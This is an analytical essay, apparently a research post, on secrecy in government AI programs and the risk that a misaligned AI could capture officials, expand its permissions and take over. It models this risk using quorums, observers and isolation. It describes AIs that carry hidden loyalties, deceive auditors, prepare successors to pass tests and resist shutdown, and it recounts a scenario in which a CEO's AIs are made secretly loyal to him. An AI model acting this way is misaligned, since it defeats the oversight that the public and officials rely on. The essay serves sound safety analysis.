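Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked the court to order the government to release what it could by September 30, with an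 index justifying anything withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

The government answered on October 30 by withholding everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The letter and index are public, however, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what they list:

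| Withheld records | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before release | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

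Keeping the lists of partners secret is easy to defend, because they come from companies' confidential customer lists and a rival country would like to know who gets a powerful model early. The case for hiding the framework's legal basis is weaker, because the only record the government cites on that point is the draft order, which the public can't read. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

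The framework covers companies' models, not a secret government program, and its seven pages can't contain much technical detail. But the same companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks. If a test in the framework missed a serious fault, a scientist outside the government could not point it out.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department agency that does much of the government's testing, has also become less visible. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A new director lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now its acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August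 Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the center, and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe the White House taking a more direct role in supervising the center.

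Critics fear that officials could alter or bury test results to please the AI industry. Others say that being closer to the President could bring the center more of the attention and money it needs. Both may be right. A tester with access to the President can get a dangerous model stopped faster than one unknown to the White House, but will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the President.

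Cairncross's office also wrote the letter that withheld the framework. If the reports are accurate, the same official has a say over both the testers and what the public may learn about the testing rules. The testers would then no longer be independent, because they would answer to the leaders whose decisions their results might call into question.

### When insiders raise concerns

Employees often notice a problem before inspectors do, but they have to feel able to report it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

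The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

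Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and the company may also have enforced it more strictly because of what they were saying, or to whom. Their colleagues may become more cautious without knowing the answer. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

The dispute is public because the three were free to tell a reporter their side. Someone who lost her clearance in a secret government program could go to an inspector general or a cleared member of Congress, but she might go to prison for talking to a newspaper. Her former colleagues might hear only that she had mishandled classified information, and she couldn't show them the evidence that she hadn't.

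### Can cleared critics do the job without publicity?

The surveillance program is also the best evidence for the opposite view, that insiders can find a secret program's faults if the right people are given access. Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey got the program changed 21 months before the first newspaper story about it. None of the three opposed the program. Philbin and Goldsmith looked for a better legal argument to keep it going, and in May 2004 they finished a 108-page opinion on the parts that remained.

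A few specialists can greatly improve the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a good lawyer who reads a flawed legal opinion has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw. If three such lawyers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 88 percent. If a person without legal training has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would take about two thousand of them to do as well. Three lawyers are also much less likely to leak the secret than two thousand people. Adding a few good critics therefore adds little risk of a leak, and it helps most when a program has only one critic or none.

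Public debate made the surveillance lawful and put a court in charge of it, but the government could then do more of it. After the newspaper stories, the program's interceptions came under court orders, and the President let his own authorization expire in February 2007. Congress then passed laws in 2007 and 2008 that, according to the Inspectors General, gave the government even broader authority to intercept international communications than the President had claimed for the part of the program he had acknowledged.

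Still, the cleared critics depended on a good deal of luck. Nobody had arranged for a second opinion, and the review began only because Yoo changed jobs. The White House chose his successor and could have picked someone more inclined to defend what Yoo had written. Goldsmith gained access to the program only because Philbin argued for it.

They also had less formal power than the outcome suggests. The law didn't require the Attorney General to certify the program, and on March 12 Goldsmith himself advised Comey that the President's decision about its legality was binding on the whole executive branch. Bush probably changed his mind because he faced losing the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI, which would have been front-page news. The lawyers never went to the press, but they could threaten resignations that the public would notice. If forty unknown people worked on a secret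 AI, several could resign without the press finding out.

We also know about Philbin and Goldsmith only because the secret came out. Congress ordered the inspectors' report after the newspaper stories, and the classified version became partly public only after The New York Times sued, as DOJ OIG acknowledged when it announced the release. Other secret programs may have quietly fixed their faults or left them in place. We can't count how many did either, so we can't infer from one success how often cleared critics succeed.

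Reviewers of a secret AI would have a harder job than the lawyers did. Goldsmith and Philbin could compare Yoo's opinions with a law that nobody in the program had written or could change. Reviewers of the AI would have no such text for checking which general an honest adviser would have recommended, and if they found a fault, they would still have to persuade officials who had come to trust the AI. New reviewers would have no past approvals to defend, and they would help most if they arrived on a fixed schedule and someone outside the program chose them.

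## How much power would a captured circle give an AI?

If a misaligned AI captured every leader of a secret program, so that they served its aims without knowing it, the AI could still achieve only what those leaders could get other people or machines to do. Through leaders who run one research laboratory, it could steer that laboratory's experiments and spending, but it could do far more through leaders who advise the president and direct weapons.

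### What the leaders might control

Leaders have the most direct control over the AI's permissions. They can connect it to another network, let it run programs without approval, or have it monitor its successor. A captured circle would probably start with these changes, because they may need nobody else's consent and would make later steps easier. But officials higher up can take permissions away. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency had lost the use of an Anthropic model because of White House limits. An AI that had captured only the agency's leaders could not have prevented that.

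Leaders also influence what the president and Congress hear, and an AI may write the first draft of their reports. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials doing this on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a separate program that uses AI to help manage classification. An AI with that job could affect who learns of a problem as well as how a report describes it.

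How much control a captured circle would give an AI over weapons, budgets and appointments depends on who is in the circle. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

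Nothing public suggests that the force runs a secret AI or takes advice from one, and the president hadn't said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). But its members already have a lot of authority in their own jobs. Clayton, for example, is one of the six officials who can create a special access program. An AI that advised such a group could affect intelligence, military technology, hiring and public money through fewer than a dozen people.

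### Why seizing power has taken so many people

A leader who wants to rule alone has always needed soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Davidson and colleagues argue that this dependence spreads power through a society, because all these people can refuse. The researchers count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well.

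A coup can be much less likely to succeed if it needs many people. Suppose it fails if any of them refuses and raises the alarm, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is then 0.7 percent for a plan that needs 500 people and 90 percent for a plan that needs ten. This assumes that people decide independently, but real soldiers watch what others do, which is why coup leaders try to look as if they have already won.

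Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power to almost none. Machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and strikes would lose their force if machines also did the strikers' jobs. The whole army wouldn't have to be automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could stop other units from intervening.

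The argument is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and in some versions also about robots that can replace soldiers. Models have improved greatly since Davidson and colleagues published it in April 2025, but no country has replaced its army with robots.

### Which risk factors does secrecy worsen?

The three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* are AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

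Secrecy worsens exclusive access most, because it is partly meant to keep people away from the AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that heads of state and military leaders could demand unrestricted use of an AI on national security grounds, and that employees would have trouble stopping them. Once AI can do AI research, the project may not need many employees. The few people left could have an AI far better at strategy and hacking than anyone else's, and could hide how capable it was.

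Like a spy, an AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution while working for one person. If it helps design the next AI, it can pass that loyalty on. Military testing might come too late, because a compromised AI inside the laboratory could already have prepared its successors to pass the tests. Such an AI could also do poor work for everyone except the person it serves, and give that person's opponents bad advice.

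Secrecy can both reduce and increase this danger. Guards and vetting make it harder for a foreign agent to tamper with training. But Davidson and colleagues worry most about senior insiders, and a small compartment has fewer people who might catch one. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty need the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code, and a secret program has a ready excuse to withhold all of them. Security would help much more if it also restricted what the leaders could do alone.

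Open loyalty to leaders depends least on secrecy, because a president can demand it in public. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a military hurries to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. No clear rule covers conflicts between the two, so in some circumstances the robots would obey an illegal order. Secrecy makes this worse if it keeps the robots' instructions from lawyers and legislators who would have noticed the missing rule.

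The factors also strengthen each other. A head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, then ask it whether those systems were obedient enough.

### The company chief who takes power quietly

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells a story in which one person's private access to an AI leads to a human takeover. The chief executive of OpenBrain, the company from *AI 2027*, fears that the government will push him aside. He has a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether it could make the company's future AIs secretly loyal to him. It could, if he switched off some monitors and gave it access to certain databases and computers.

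He uses secrecy as a cover to get the missing permissions. The company has just discovered Chinese spies, so he tells a few submissive employees that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. Fear of spies has also stopped the company's teams from talking to each other, and nobody works out what he has done.

The government later creates an oversight committee and removes the chief executive's special access, but the AIs already serve him. They help persuade the government to merge rival projects into OpenBrain's, and they deceive the auditors that rival companies send. They also hide flaws in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, though he never needs to exploit them. A political ally of his wins the presidency, and he gradually becomes the real ruler while Congress and the president keep their titles.

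Members of the project's team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming no AI takeover happens. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 50 percent chance would halve those figures, for an overall chance of 1 to 10 percent. Counting small groups as well as lone executives would raise the estimate. These figures are guesses about a company. The leaders of a government program would start with legal powers that the chief executive in the story has to acquire, though they might understand the AI less well.

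The story also depends on several conditions all being true. Developers must have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, while nobody can confidently check what goals an AI has. The AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension. One company must also be well ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive must want power and take the chance to seize it.

### If the AI chose the aim

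The chief executive can't inspect his AI's goals either. If the training went wrong, he might do everything in the story and then find that the AI had been using him. The AI Futures Project says the two cases would look basically identical from outside, and hopes this will deter some people from trying. Davidson and colleagues think a coup using a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the people who launched it.

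An AI with its own aim could also work through a leader who had no wish to rule, such as a conscientious official who trusted its advice. The AI would use her authority and wouldn't need her to be ambitious, so screening leaders for a hunger for power wouldn't help. The 2 to 20 percent range doesn't include this risk, because it is conditional on no AI takeover.

But an AI that works through a captured official loses its influence if she changes her mind, retires or dies, unless it has also captured her successor or can manage without people. A human dictator can keep relying on followers, as rulers always have, but the AI would have to use the official's authority to gain more durable power, such as control of machines or of the staff who could switch it off. A steady expansion of its permissions might therefore be the best warning sign, and could appear long before anything that looked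 like a coup.

### What stays outside the circle

Even a president can't turn a government to a new purpose just by giving orders. Courts can block a policy, and state governments run elections. Governors command their own National Guard units unless the president takes them into federal service. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. In 2004, a few threatened resignations were probably enough to make President Bush change a secret surveillance program.

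Congress can withhold money and legal authority. The Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centers, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it is asking Congress to pay for government-owned ones. It also wants to bring its drone programs under one four-star headquarters, an Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027, and a command of this kind must be authorized by law. But according to a November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," so leaders may be able to get part of what they want without a vote.

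Courts have a similar limitation. Anthropic mostly won its California case against the Pentagon, but the Pentagon had blacklisted the company under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the second designation still stood because a different court hadn't suspended it, Vincent reported. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

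That move did bring one safeguard, because the Pentagon now uses several companies' models. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, mainly because he worried about being stuck with one that fell behind. Davidson and colleagues recommend several independent suppliers for a different reason, so that one compromised AI can't reach every military system. Having several models protects against bad advice only if somebody asks a second model the same question and takes a different answer seriously.

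The war in Iran shows that an order can fall far short of its aim even when the armed forces carry it out. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of AI and killed Iran's supreme leader. Nearly nine months later, the United States had no conclusive victory, and the president and vice president acknowledged that the conflict had probably contributed to their party's midterm defeats. Taking over one's own country is a different task from defeating another, but a captured president would still face voters and opponents who don't follow orders.

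These limits work best against orders that are illegal or obviously strange, but a misaligned AI could do a lot with orders that are neither. Officials don't refuse to process routine promotions, and a court can't overturn an appointment because a better candidate existed. Still, a general who was promoted because of the AI's slanted advice doesn't work for the AI. She has her own views and her own staff, and the AI would have to influence her separately. Capturing one office therefore falls far short of capturing a state, as long as people hold most of the other offices and do most of the work.

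### Adviser or operator?

How much those people protect against a captured circle depends on whether the AI gives advice or runs operations itself.

| | AI that advises | AI that runs operations |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs from people | Someone to act on each recommendation | Permission in advance |
| Who might stop a harmful act | Staff who receive the order | Monitors, if they are fast enough |
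| What captured leaders add | Slanted decisions | Wider permissions and weaker monitoring |
| What ends its influence | Leaders stop listening or leave office | Someone cuts off its access |

The public record of 2026 mostly shows AI that assists and advises. GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026). Maven, the Palantir system that helps commanders choose targets, had over 100,000 users by September, twice as many as in January.

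An AI adviser can come close to running operations if people don't have time to question it. Harper quotes a Pentagon official as saying that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Many people can share the checking, but critics at a September hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that could add to the time pressure.

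Independent staff advice may also become rarer. One official told Vincent that he doesn't let his team bring him any product they haven't run through AI at least once. He wanted them to learn a new skill, but under such a rule, a leader who hopes to check an AI's advice against his staff's would be comparing it with work that had also been through AI.

AI has begun to run operations on computer networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command trains agents in a closed test environment and then lets them work inside the Army's own network, where human operators check their work. Its commander said that no agent had strayed and that the command treats each one "just like a human operator." He also described gradually reducing the guardrails as the agents learn.

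The same command wants agents that can attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage program for agents that would navigate an enemy's computer systems on their own and disable or delete targets, work that human soldiers have mostly done until now. Hacking needs no robots and few people, so it is probably the first way a captured circle could enable an AI to act without the consent of many people. A secret program could already have gone further than these documents show.

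## A worked comparison of the two effects

A government could isolate its AI, let more people inspect it, or do both. A small model can show how much each choice would lower the risk of an AI takeover and which assumptions the answer depends on. Nobody has measured the model's inputs for a real secret program, so the values here are illustrative, and the results are useful for comparing programs but not as forecasts.

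The model starts with a misaligned AI that tries to take over. The AI has a chance *E* of succeeding through external channels, for example by copying itself to outside computers, and a chance *H* of capturing enough officials to form a quorum. The chance that at least one of these works is 1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *H*).

Independent observers may still catch the AI. If there are *m* of them and each has a chance *s* of noticing in time, they all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. The risk is therefore

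risk = [1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *H*)] × (1 − *s*)^*m*.

Let each official have a 0.2 chance of capture, independently of the others. For a lone director, *H* is 0.2. If any three of five officials can approve a decision, the AI needs at least three of them:

*H* = 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If it needs five of nine, *H* falls to 0.020. We can't infer from persuasion experiments on volunteers whether 0.2 is realistic for a senior official. Let *E* be 0.02 for an isolated AI and 0.20 for a connected one, although real isolation might help much more or much less. Let *s*, each observer's chance of noticing, be 0.05.

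### Four programs

| Program | Isolated? | Who must agree | Observers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone director | Yes | One director | 5 | 16.7% |
| Small committee | Yes | Three of five | 5 | 5.9% |
| Connected program | No | Five of nine | 50 | 1.7% |
| Combined program | Yes | Five of nine | 50 | 0.3% |

Replacing the director with a small committee cuts the risk by almost two thirds without adding observers. The connected program has an even lower risk, although its AI is ten times as likely to succeed through external channels. Its fifty observers have a 92 percent chance of catching the AI, compared with 23 percent for five. The combined program has the lowest risk because it has both the air gap and the observers.

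The order changes if observers are useless. With *s* = 0, the small committee's risk is 7.7 percent and the connected program's is 21.6 percent, so isolation is worth more than the larger group. The two programs tie when

(1 − *s*)^45 = 0.0768 / 0.2157,

which gives an *s* of about 0.023, or one chance in 44. If observers are better than that, the connected program is safer. If they are worse, the small committee is.

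The combined program doesn't depend on its observers in the same way. Even with *s* = 0, its risk is 3.9 percent, lower than the small committee's, because the AI has to capture five officials instead of three.

However, the formula overstates how much observers help. At *s* = 0.05, adding 45 observers divides the risk by ten, whatever the values of *E* and *H*. The connected program would still be slightly safer than the small committee if *E* were 0.75, meaning that an AI with an internet connection usually succeeded unless someone caught it. This surprising result depends on each of the 45 extra people having a separate chance to notice the problem. The low values of *H* depend on a similar assumption about the officials.

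### Why shared advice weakens a quorum

Suppose all the officials rely on the same trusted aide to tell them whether the AI's advice is sound. The AI has a 0.2 chance of winning over the aide, and if it does, it wins over everyone. *H* is then 0.2 however many officials have to agree. The small committee's risk rises to 16.7 percent, the same as the lone director's. The combined program's risk rises from 0.3 to 1.7 percent, which is still low because the program has observers.

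The aide could equally be a briefing paper that everyone reads, or a single argument from the AI that either convinces them all or doesn't. A secret ballot wouldn't solve the problem, because people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake if they share evidence or a way of thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

Most real committees would fall somewhere between full independence and full reliance on an aide. A standard model of voting, which Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, relates to ordinary measures of correlation, includes an "opinion leader" whom each voter follows with probability π. Otherwise, voters use their own judgment. If the AI has a 0.2 chance of capturing the leader and the same chance with each official's own judgment, *H* comes out as follows:

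| Chance of following the shared adviser (π) | *H*, three of five | *H*, five of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When officials follow the adviser half the time, the larger committee is slightly easier to capture than the smaller one. If the AI has won over the adviser, each official has a 0.6 chance of siding with it, so adding officials makes a majority more likely to side with it. Karge gives a threshold for this kind of influence, which is π = 0.375 with these numbers. Below that value, a large enough committee is almost impossible to capture, but above it *H* approaches 0.2 as the committee grows.

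*Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. If shared circumstances can make every member more likely to be wrong than right, adding members cannot remove the risk that the majority is wrong. If those circumstances only add some noise, a larger committee still reduces the risk, but more slowly.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. If three such readers saw the same wrong suggestion, decided separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong about 57 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. That is slightly worse than a single reader who saw the suggestion, who would be wrong 54.5 percent of the time.

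Experience may sometimes protect people completely from an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as normal whether or not the AI had raised a false alarm. Among inexperienced readers, false alarms reduced that count from 19 to 7. But thirty readings is a small sample, and a radiologist can check the AI's output against the scan, unlike an official deciding whom to promote.

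Giving each official an AI from a different company would do less to restore independence than it seems, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

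These are ordinary errors, and two companies' models wouldn't necessarily share a hidden aim, so a second model might expose a deliberate lie more often than an error of this kind. People may also ignore the models' answers. Spiro found no clear sign that skilled human forecasters had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, though the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

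Whether shared judgment is harmful also depends on what the officials are voting on. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) describes two judgments that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4 percent of the time and at least one is wrong 36 percent of the time. If their errors are identical, both of these figures are 20 percent.

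Independence between two officials protects the government if both must agree to connect the AI to a new network. It helps the AI if both must agree to shut it down, because the AI then needs to capture only one of them, and independence makes that easier. If shutdown required the unanimous agreement of five independent officials, the AI would have a 67 percent chance of blocking it. A program should therefore require very few signatures to shut the AI down, even if it requires many to expand the AI's permissions.

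### Fifty observers who miss the same thing

Observers can share blind spots too. With *s* at 0.05, the connected program's fifty observers have to be as effective as about 25 independent ones for its risk to be lower than the small committee's, assuming the committee's own five are independent. If the fifty were only as effective as five independent observers, the connected program's risk would be 16.7 percent, as high as the lone director's.

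Suppose instead that a quarter of the ways the AI could misbehave are invisible to every observer, and that each observer has a 0.067 chance of noticing the rest, so that *s* still averages 0.05. The small committee's risk is then 6.0 percent and the connected program's is 5.9 percent, so almost all the advantage of having fifty observers is gone. Even a million observers would only lower the connected program's risk to 5.4 percent. The combined program's risk stays at about 1.1 percent, because its air gap and larger quorum still work when the observers see nothing.

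The figure of a quarter is invented, but shared blind spots are common in the nearest available data. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read transcripts of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer which signaling convention each player was using. When a player had received a hint, which was the only useful evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11 percent of the time. But the chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16 percent with GPT-5.4-mini to 9 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4 and 0.15 percent. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth about 1.1 independent readers.

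Using different models helps a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families and found that it provided about as much information as two independent judges. If fifty human observers use a few AI tools to read the logs, *m* could be much closer to two than to fifty.

People share fewer errors than models do, but even good judges share some. In a forecasting tournament that Beaumaster and Schrater also analyzed, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, about twenty times as often as independent forecasters would have been. Forecasters who could see their teammates' predictions were wrong together about 15 percent more often than forecasters on different teams. Those who shared only their training showed no such increase. People may not have joined teams at random, so this is weak evidence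 that seeing teammates' predictions caused the shared errors. Still, it favors splitting observers into groups that don't see each other's conclusions until they have written down their own.

Extra observers may also make everyone less careful. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the danger they are there to reduce. One reason is shirking, where each guard assumes somebody else is watching. If having 49 colleagues halved each observer's chance of noticing, from 0.05 to 0.025, the connected program would lose its advantage over the small committee.

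### Could the observers become channels?

An observer who reads the AI's output is another person it might influence, and an observer who can enter the building might carry something out. Guards pose the same problem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a man whose principal guard assassinated him in 2011. The guard was a trusted confidant who had worked with the family for seven years.

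If each of the 45 extra observers adds 0.001 to *E*, then *E* in the combined program rises from 0.02 to 0.065, but the risk rises only from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The combined program would become as risky as the small committee only if each extra observer added about 0.017, which is almost as much as all the external channels of an isolated AI together.

The figure of 0.001 is about four times the highest yearly chance of a leak per person that Grimes estimated, but this is only weak evidence that the figure is cautious. His estimates are lower bounds, and leaking a secret is different from helping an AI to escape, which an observer might do without realizing it. The better reason to doubt this objection is that many observers could work from printed logs and test results, with no way to speak to the AI or connect it to anything.

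If the extra observers have no independent chance of noticing anything, though, even a small increase in *E* does harm with no offsetting benefit. Fifty people who all read the same summary would add fifty possible channels but perhaps only one useful check.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that an observer who notices a fault can get someone to act on it. Suppose the observers can report only to the officials. A captured quorum would ignore them, so they could stop only an AI that was using external channels. The formula becomes

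risk = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *E* × (1 − *s*)^*m*.

With the original inputs, the combined program's risk rises from 0.3 to 2.1 percent, and the small committee's rises from 5.9 to 7.2 percent. If the officials also share one adviser, every program has a risk of 20 or 21 percent. Fifty observers and an air gap then make almost no difference, because the AI needs only the adviser and nobody can overrule the officials. Observers therefore need a way to reach someone outside the quorum who can stop the program.

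The original formula may also overstate the effect of capture, because it counts a captured quorum as a completed takeover even if the officials run only a laboratory. If capture led to takeover one time in ten, the small committee's risk would fall to 2.0 percent and the connected program's to 1.6 percent. The value of *s* at which the two risks are equal would rise from 0.023 to 0.045, almost as high as the 0.05 assumed here, so the case for isolation is stronger when the officials have less power.

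Every figure is also conditional on the AI being misaligned and trying to take over. Secrecy could make that less likely by keeping out saboteurs, or more likely by keeping out researchers who might catch mistakes in training. At *s* = 0.05, secrecy would have to reduce the probability of such an attempt by a factor of 3.6 for the small committee to match the connected program. If observers never noticed anything, secrecy would have to increase that probability by a factor of 2.8 to cancel the small committee's advantage.

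The model also omits the risk of human takeover, which a lower *E* does not reduce. A lone director could attempt a takeover without anyone's agreement, while a committee of nine would need five members to agree, and fifty observers might notice. Including this risk would probably raise the total most for the lone director.
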